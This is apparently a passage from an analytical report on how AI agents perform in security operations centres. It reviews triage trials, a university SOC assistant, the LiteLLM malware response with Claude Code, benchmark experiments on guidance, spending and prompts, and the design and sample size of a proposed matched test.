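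*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with help from AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In a real investigation, checking a "harmless" verdict could mean searching several more machines, which is far more work than rereading an email.

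### Letting the agent close emails by itself

In normal use, Microsoft's agent closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to analysts. About 88% of the emails in Bono's collection were harmless, so an accurate agent would close about that share.

Most of the time saved comes from skipping the emails that the agent didn't flag. Bono calculated that analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they read only the flagged ones. Analysts who read the whole queue with the agent's verdicts took 11% less time than those without AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

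The 6.5 figure also depends on the agent making no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails. In Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples, the agent caught roughly 80% of malicious emails, and roughly 80% of its warnings were correct. At that accuracy, the improvement is fivefold, or about threefold if 20% of the emails are malicious.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reading the emails that the agent has cleared. His own results point the other way when the agent catches only 80% of attacks. For every 100 malicious emails:

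Flagged by the agent and caught by an analyst: 80 × 88% ≈ 70

Cleared by the agent but caught by an analyst who reads everything: 20 × 54% ≈ 11

A team that reads only the flagged emails would catch about 70% of attacks, and one that reads everything would catch about 81%. Analysts without AI caught 79%, so reading only the flagged emails may miss somewhat more attacks than working without AI, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A team that previously had no time to read most reported emails would still catch more than it did before.

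Microsoft (2026) advertises "independent" randomised studies in which the agent made verdicts 77% more accurate. That figure matches Bono's trial, which a Microsoft employee ran. It refers to a rise in F1 from 0.53 to 0.93, which requires an agent that makes no mistakes. With an agent that is 80% accurate, F1 reaches 0.77, a rise of 48%.

### An AI assistant in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes everyday use in more detail. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's SOC during a 14-month study and built an AI assistant for the job. Given an alert, the assistant looks up suspicious addresses, searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't change anything on the network or close a case.

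Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real cases between late April and the end of July 2026. It ran on a computer inside the SOC, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model that is far from the strongest available.

| Part of the AI's draft | Cases where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 of 108 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 of 108 (67%) |
| The recommendation | 74 of 108 (69%) |

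Most disagreements concerned cases that the assistant had called uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of those 40 uncertain cases as harmless, and 15 of the 26 involved alerts about a tunnelling service that lets people reach their own devices remotely. The analysts knew that students at the university often run such services, but the assistant had no tool that provided this information. In seven other cases, the assistant reported an attack but the analyst judged the activity harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of the seven a clear mistake by the assistant and the rest matters of judgement.

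The assistant called another 38 cases harmless, and the published counts imply that the analysts agreed every time. The assistant may have been right in all 38, or the analysts may have trusted its reassurance too easily, as in Microsoft's trial. Nobody independently reinvestigated the cases, so the study doesn't show which is true.

The analysts showed some caution, though. They used the assistant on only three cases in its first four weeks, because its reports summarised search results in text that they would have had to check. They used it much more once it began attaching screenshots of the results, and in the last four weeks it handled 48% of the SOC's cases. One analyst also asked the assistant where a suspicious web address had come from and found that it had invented the address. Screenshots make false statements easier to catch, but they don't show which searches the assistant failed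 to run.

The researchers estimate that the three most frequent users saved 30–50% of their time. One closed cases in a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated that they would take about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, but had estimated 8 minutes for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, while the times without AI are only the analysts' estimates. Analysts also chose which cases to give the assistant and may have picked those it was likely to handle well.

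### How much security teams delegate

Other records show mostly limited use of AI. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire, where 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. Each analyst asked about seven questions a month on average, mostly about routine, low-risk tasks such as interpreting technical data and editing text.

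More recent surveys suggest that many teams still limit what AI can do without human approval. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Among teams using AI in the SOC, 57% required a person to review every verdict, and only 30% let it carry out even low-risk actions automatically. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that only a minority of SOC staff would trust a language model to make decisions on its own. Their main worry was that it would dismiss a real attack, so one expert wanted models tuned to raise more false alarms.

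Teams also differ on how much value AI has delivered. Cybersensus' *AI in the SOC Is Everywhere and Delivering Almost Nothing* reports on a survey of roughly 200 SOCs in early 2026. In it, 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the other 71% said "some" value or none. The title exaggerates this result by treating some value as almost nothing.

Evidence on reversed decisions is limited. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) compared how often security teams at 378 organisations reopened closed incidents before and after adopting Microsoft's AI tools. After the researchers filtered the data, adoption was associated with a 68% fall in reopened incidents. In the unfiltered data, the fall was 19% and not statistically significant. The organisations chose whether to adopt the tools, so other changes they made at the time could explain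 part of any improvement.

Microsoft also says its phishing agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month. This is a vendor's claim about one customer, and hours saved don't show how many attacks the agent missed.

### Why faster handling can hide missed attacks

Average handling time can fall substantially without any improvement on difficult cases. Suppose a SOC handles 800 routine alerts that take 10 minutes each and 200 complex ones that take an hour each. The average is 20 minutes. If an AI system closes the routine alerts in one minute each and the complex ones still take an hour, the average drops by 36%, to 12.8 minutes.

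Like the human accuracy figures in *SIR-Bench*, error rates from working teams leave out missed attacks that nobody later finds. If a team faces ten attacks, catches seven and later discovers one of the three it missed, its records show one miss in eight attacks (12.5%), although the true rate is three in ten (30%).

Trials with planted attacks avoid this problem and can also reveal warning signs to look for in real cases. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI triage on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were attacks. Agents often dismissed attacks after their searches returned no records. An improved agent, AIDA, always retrieved some records before deciding on an attack, and missed only seven. Four of those seven still involved at least one empty search. A security team could look for empty searches when choosing which AI-closed cases to check, since an empty result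 may mean that the agent searched the wrong place or that a machine had stopped sending its logs.

Closing an alert also doesn't prove that anyone removed the attacker, so a team can't measure the success of its repairs by counting closed alerts. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that security software had already marked as dealt with 51% of the machines that live scans found to be infected. The figure leaves out machines that were successfully cleaned, so it isn't the failure rate for all repairs.

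All these comparisons should also consider what security teams would realistically do without AI. Antipov cites a survey of 1,450 security professionals in which organisations left 63% of alerts unhandled. The survey came from Vectra AI, a company that sells threat detection. If the figure is even roughly right, an AI system that misses some attacks may still find others that nobody would have looked for.

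### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

One real incident with a published transcript shows in detail how a person and a model divided the work. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used tool for sending requests to language models, to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Callum McMahon, whom Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, identifies as the engineer who reported it, investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) gives this timeline:

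| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | The attacker uploads the malicious version |
| 10:58 | McMahon's computer downloads it automatically |
| 11:07 | The malware starts to install a persistence mechanism |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces a restart after 11,000 processes overwhelm the computer |
| 11:13 | He starts investigating with Claude |
| 11:40 | Claude identifies the malware |
| 11:58 | A fresh download confirms that PyPI is still distributing it |
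| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |

McMahon began by asking how he could find out what had happened, so this case was more open-ended than any of the trials. Claude wrongly answered at first that the suspicious command was "not malware" and that a runaway process, probably one of its own, was to blame. It also reported finding no persistence mechanisms, although the malware had already created an empty file for one. Its next main theory was that an update to Cursor, the code editor McMahon was using, was responsible.

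McMahon told Claude to keep investigating. He had copied the start of the hidden command from a photo of his screen, and searching his installed tools for that text led Claude to the malicious file. Claude then worked out what the malware did, listed the passwords and keys it had probably stolen, checked the company's servers and drafted the public warning. McMahon asked for the server check and for a test download in an isolated environment, and he reported the attack to PyPI and LiteLLM himself. FutureSearch credits the discovery partly to his "healthy skepticism", which got Claude to look for an attack.

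Ordinary security software may have stopped the same attack much sooner on other computers. Aviatrix, a security vendor, reports that SentinelOne's AI-based software blocked the malicious package at several customers before it could run. Aviatrix is repeating another vendor's claim, and it doesn't say how many harmless programs the software blocked.

Claude first tried to repair McMahon's computer by deleting the two copies of the malicious file it found, and it recommended clearing all the downloaded packages. But when McMahon later reopened Cursor, it triggered the malicious package again, and he had to ask Claude to check that the files were gone.

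## Experiments that vary one condition, and the test still missing

Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in Boss of the SOC, where every question has a set answer. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 3.8% of the malicious events in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, where the agent hunts without a question. Subtracting one score from the other gives 90 percentage points, but this isn't a measure of the gap, because almost everything else differs too:

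| | Boss of the SOC | Cyber Defense Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Evidence | Logs of two incidents, public since 2017 | Windows logs of 26 campaigns assembled by software |
| Tools | Log searches, code and a few outside lookups | At most 50 database queries |
| Help at the start | A question, often with the answers to earlier ones | A threat briefing |
| Score | Points for right answers, minus the cost of hints | Share of malicious events listed by exact time |

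The scoring alone could produce much of the difference. The invented agent that found every step of the freight company's break-in scored 3.8% because it didn't list the copied files one by one. It might have scored 100% if the tester had asked one question about each step.

A few experiments come closer to showing what causes differences in performance by running the same model on the same cases with different instructions, budgets or numbers of attempts. None of them includes the strongest models of late 2026.

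### Giving the agent an expert's procedure

Wang and colleagues gave several of the models in SecRespond a written procedure based on an incident response product that customers already use. The procedure describes how experts investigate a threat and organise the repairs, and it includes report templates. It contains nothing specific to the ten machines, such as expected findings or the locations of malicious files.

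With the procedure, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning score rose from 49% to 75%. It therefore recovered about 63% of the detection points it had been missing and about half of the planning points:

(88 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) ≈ 63%

(75 − 49) ÷ (100 − 49) ≈ 51%

Models with low planning scores gained the most. On SSH-Miner, the server with the weak administrator password, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's rose by 52 points.

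This is the best available evidence that missing guidance causes part of the gap. The procedure didn't say where anything was hidden on these machines, so Opus 4.7 must have been able to recognise many of the mechanisms it had missed, but hadn't looked for them.

The planning gains are harder to interpret because of the templates. A template with a space for checking each repair will prompt a model to write such checks, which earn points in SecRespond. A real responder would benefit from the same reminder, but nobody carried out the plans, so it isn't clear that the repairs themselves got better.

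The procedure also lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on a machine attacked through flaws in Java software and by 11 on one attacked through an exposed Docker service. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model stopped too early, after covering the categories in the procedure, although the attacker had left other traces.

Chance may also have played a part. Without the procedure, GLM-5.1 had the best detection score of all 23 models on the first of these machines and the second best on the other. A model that does unusually well on one run will often do worse on the next, whatever its instructions.

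### A standard workflow for threat hunting

*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* compares a fixed workflow with open-ended reasoning. Its benchmark, CyberTeam, has 30 kinds of task built from 23 public sources, such as vulnerability databases and threat reports. In the workflow version, the model handles related tasks in order, using predefined operations such as extracting names from a text or looking up published advice. In the open-ended version, it gets worked examples, reasons step by step, or follows several lines of reasoning at once.

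These are GPT-5.1's results on the five tasks that deal with response and repair:

| Task | Best open-ended method | Standard workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a response playbook | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| Adjust security settings | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| Write a software patch | 77.6% | 88.7% |
| Suggest a patching tool | 91.4% | 98.2% |
| Find relevant security advisories | 85.5% | 93.6% |

On all five tasks, the workflow retrieves outside documents as well as guiding the model. In one example, GPT-5.1 gave generic advice about the LockBit ransomware when it reasoned freely. With the workflow, it retrieved a US government alert about LockBit and gave more specific advice. The improvement could have come from the alert rather than the order of the steps.

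A more serious problem is that the published results contain patterns that separate experiments would not produce. Llama 4 Scout scored exactly 10.0 points below Llama 3.1 405B in all 25 comparisons on these five tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting*, in May 2025, before Google released Gemini 3. All 20 of its scores for "Gemini-Pro" reappear in the newer version as scores for Gemini 3. Each of the newer version's scores for Grok 4.1 is exactly 1.3 points above the earlier version's score for GPT-4o.

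Someone may have made a mistake when compiling the table. Until the researchers explain these patterns, CyberTeam's results can't count as evidence that a standard workflow helps.

The earlier version also tested whether models could plan a hunt themselves. Liu and colleagues showed each model a threat log and asked which tasks it needed to complete before a particular one. OpenAI's o3 did best overall but scored only 64% when asked what had to come before finding relevant advisories. Other models skipped necessary operations or added useless ones. For example, a Claude model named an attacker group without first looking up the evidence. However, the researchers graded answers against their own workflow, so a model that proposed a different but sensible order would have lost points.

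### Raising the spending limit

Kassianik and colleagues tested whether extra spending helps attack and investigation equally. For attack, they used Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. The agent must use a command line and Python to obtain a hidden piece of text. For investigation, they used Boss of the SOC.

Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then replayed the finished runs and counted every attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. Each cell shows the score with the $0.80 cap, the score without it, and the gain in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded scores.

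| Model | Cybench | Boss of the SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% (+18.8) | 91.3% → 93.9% (+2.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% (+2.6) | 74.1% → 81.0% (+6.9) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% (+10.3) | 73.0% → 73.0% (0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not a valid test | 73.8% → 77.8% (+4.0) |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's Cybench run already had a limit of $0.75, so removing an $0.80 cap couldn't change its score.

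Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending improves attack performance, while investigation depends more on disciplined use of tools. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash fit this pattern, but GPT-5.5 gained more on investigation than on attack.

The models had very different amounts of room to improve. GPT-5.5 had already reached 91.5% on Cybench under the cap, and Opus 4.8 had reached 91.3% on Boss of the SOC. Dividing each gain by the points still available gives a fairer comparison:

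| Model | Share of missing Cybench points gained | Share of missing Boss of the SOC points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 0% |

On this measure, GPT-5.5 gained about equally on both tests, and only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a large difference between them. The figures are also uncertain, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's 6.9-point gain runs from 1.6 to 13.6. The results don't support a general rule that spending helps attackers but not investigators.

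In a separate run, doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit on Boss of the SOC from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points. This doesn't settle whether a higher limit helps, because the model didn't use the extra money. The run with the higher limit cost $39.29 in total, compared with $43.50 for the run with the lower one. The model also reached a separate limit on the number of messages in 14 of 93 attempts.

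The replays may also exaggerate the effect of a tight budget. The agents weren't told their spending limits, and an agent told it had only $0.80 might have submitted an answer sooner.

ExCyTIn-Bench shows that AI investigators need a minimum number of turns. When Wu and colleagues raised the limit from 5 turns to 25, o4-mini's score rose from about 0.07 to 0.37. For the models they tested this way, most of the improvement came between 5 and 15 turns.

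Comparisons between attack and investigation also depend on whether the model agrees to do the task. Two models scored low on Cybench because of their companies' restrictions, not a lack of skill. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, then scored 87.2% in a later run, after the researchers' account had passed OpenAI's identity check.

### Better prompts and repeated attempts

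Wu and colleagues also varied the instructions and the number of attempts on ExCyTIn-Bench, with a limit of 15 turns. They used three models that are now old:

| Method | Attempts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1 | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.219 |
| Advice to use the alert tables | 1 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| Three worked examples | 1 | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
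| Rules and examples from earlier runs | 1 | 0.390 | 0.311 | 0.265 |
| Worked examples with retries | Up to 3 | 0.563 | 0.423 | 0.378 |
| Worked examples, with a review of the mistake before each retry | Up to 3 | 0.563 | 0.452 | 0.414 |

Better instructions raised GPT-4o's score by half without extra attempts, but o3-mini gained much less. AuditBench's more detailed prompt also produced large gains for some models.

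The retries are less realistic. The test software checks the score after each attempt and lets the agent try again if the answer was wrong. Real responders aren't told whether their answer is right, so a security team that investigated the same incident three times would have to decide which investigation to believe.

Even with this help, GPT-4o tended to fail the same questions each time. If its chance of a correct answer were 0.354 on every question, three independent attempts would include at least one success 73% of the time (1 − 0.646³), but its actual score was 0.563. Reviewing its mistakes didn't raise that score, although it helped the two smaller models a little.

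### Four explanations of the gap

The gap could come from the length of the task, missing guidance, a weak harness or faults in the scoring. Each explanation predicts a different result when testers change one condition:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Scores fall as an attack requires more linked steps, even when the agent has a question. Correcting the agent's findings halfway through restores much of the loss. | Errors spread between questions in SIABench, but strong models complete long attacks |
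| Missing guidance | A general checklist raises scores on the open task much more than on the guided one. | Opus 4.7's gains in SecRespond |
| Weak harness | Better record-keeping, or a check before finishing, raises scores without telling the agent what to look for. | Large gains in simulated attacks, with little direct evidence from incident response |
| Scoring faults | The gap shrinks when experts mark every version against the same list of findings. | Exact timestamps in the Cyber Defense Benchmark penalise agents that understand an attack |

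Several of these could be true at once. The effects of guidance and the harness are especially hard to separate because a harness can contain a checklist. Testers could separate them by giving one group of agents a checklist in a basic harness and another group a harness that keeps records but has no checklist.

A model may also be unable to interpret the evidence, as when models failed to decode hidden commands on SecRespond's Windows machines. It should then fail the short version as well as the long one, so there would be no gap between the two.

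### A matched test

A better test would use the same incidents at every level of openness. The testers would stage new attacks and keep them private until the test was over, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Each incident would come in four versions:

- The agent gets a few relevant log entries and a question.
- The agent gets all the logs and a question.
- The agent gets all the logs and one alert.
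- The agent gets all the logs and no alert.

The model, harness, tools and total budget would stay the same. A version in which the agent can act would need a separate comparison, because the agent's actions would change what happens next.

Experts would first list what a good investigation should establish. For the freight company, the list would contain the foreign login, the move to the file server, the scheduled task and the theft of the contracts. In the versions with questions, the agent would answer one question about each finding, each in a separate run so that no question could give away the answer to another. In the versions without questions, experts would check whether the agent's report contained the same four findings.

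Some questions should be about events that never happened, such as the attacker creating a new account. Otherwise the agent could infer from every question that there was something to find. The test would also need harmless cases, so that an agent couldn't do well by reporting everything as an attack. Refusals should count separately from wrong answers.

Human responders would work on the same incidents with the same tools. A model can start afresh on each version of an incident, but people remember what they have seen, so each person should get only one version, chosen at random. Without human results, a drop in a model's score could simply mean that the open task is harder for everyone.

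### How many incidents the test needs

Suppose an incident counts as solved only if the agent establishes every finding and makes no harmful false claim. If a model solves 80% of incidents with questions and 60% without, the number of incidents needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

This assumes that each version uses different incidents. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Rounded up, the test needs about 80 incidents per version. The number depends heavily on the size of the drop:

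| Solved with questions | Solved without questions | Incidents needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | About 20 |
| 80% | 60% | About 80 |
| 80% | 70% | About 290 |

ExCyTIn-Bench has eight attacks and SecRespond has ten machines. If a test with ten incidents per version produced scores of 80% and 60%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −19 to +59 points, which is compatible with no gap.

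Asking more questions about the same incidents helps only a little. ExCyTIn-Bench has 589 questions and SecRespond has 280 checkpoints, but a model that misunderstands one attack is likely to get many of its questions wrong. Repeated runs have the same limit. If k is the number of runs per incident and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same incident, the effective number of independent results is:

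incidents × k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If runs on the same incident have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs on each of ten incidents give only about as much information as 18 independent runs. Repeats are still necessary to measure an agent's reliability, which matters because a team may get only one run during a real incident.

Testing both versions on the same incidents can reduce the number needed. Suppose the model solves 25% of incidents only with questions and 5% only without them, and gets the same result in both versions on the rest. About 57 incidents would then be enough, compared with about 160 in total if each version used a separate set. Even if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, the test would need only about 80 incidents.

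Staging that many incidents is a lot of work but seems feasible, since Amazon researchers staged attacks based on 129 incident patterns for SIR-Bench.

### How SOC-bench compares

Cai and colleagues have proposed SOC-bench, a test that would capture much more of a real incident. It is so far only a design, with no results for any model. It would recreate the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, and give an AI system five linked tasks:

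- Detect that a large attack is under way.
- Work out which files and machines the attacker encrypted.
- Determine whether data left the network, and when, how and how much.
- Reconstruct the attack and find the way in.
- Recommend containment actions.

New evidence would arrive in 30-minute stages, including false alarms and late complaints from employees who can't open their files. The system would have to work out how the tasks depend on one another. This test is closer to a real incident response than any that models have taken so far.

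The scoring allows for some uncertainty. For example, the system gets full marks for estimating the start of the data theft to within five minutes, and for estimating the amount stolen to within 10 gigabytes. Containment is harder to score. A plan gets full marks for its actions only if they exactly match a set answer, although Cai and colleagues acknowledge that several responses may be reasonable at the same stage.

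SOC-bench meets few of the requirements of the matched test. It uses a single, famous incident. Half of the points for reconstructing the attack depend on naming the attacker's way in and citing evidence for it. A model may already know the way in from public reports, and would then only need to find log entries that fit. The researchers chose a past attack to make the test realistic, but a new attack built from common methods could be realistic without being famous.

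The answer forms also contain hints. In one task, a system has to decide whether the activity looks like ransomware, and in another, it has to list encrypted files on the form. A system that saw both forms could guess the answer to the first task before reading any logs, despite the researchers' rule against hints between tasks.

Because the evidence follows the historical attack, the system's recommendations wouldn't change what happens next. If it recommended disconnecting a server at one stage, the attacker could still be using that server at the next. SOC-bench would test whether a system can keep up with a developing incident, but not whether it can stop one. The design also doesn't vary the amount of guidance or include a trial with human responders, so even a very low score wouldn't show how much guidance matters or how far the system falls short of people.

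### Results that would confirm or refute the gap

The matched test would confirm the gap if a model did clearly worse without questions than with them, on the same incidents and under the same scoring. With 80 separate incidents per version, scores of 80% and 60% would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34 points for the difference, which excludes zero.

Human results would show whether this was a particular weakness of the model or whether the harder task would also make people drop from 80% to 60%. Testing whether the model drops more than people do takes more data, about 140 incidents in each of the four groups (models and people, with and without questions). People would have to complete about 280 investigations, which at one working day each is more than a year's work for one analyst.

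Equal scores would be evidence against the gap if the test were large enough. If a model solved 80% of 80 incidents in both versions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, which would rule out a 20-point gap but not a 10-point one. With only eight or ten incidents, equal scores would be very weak evidence against a gap.
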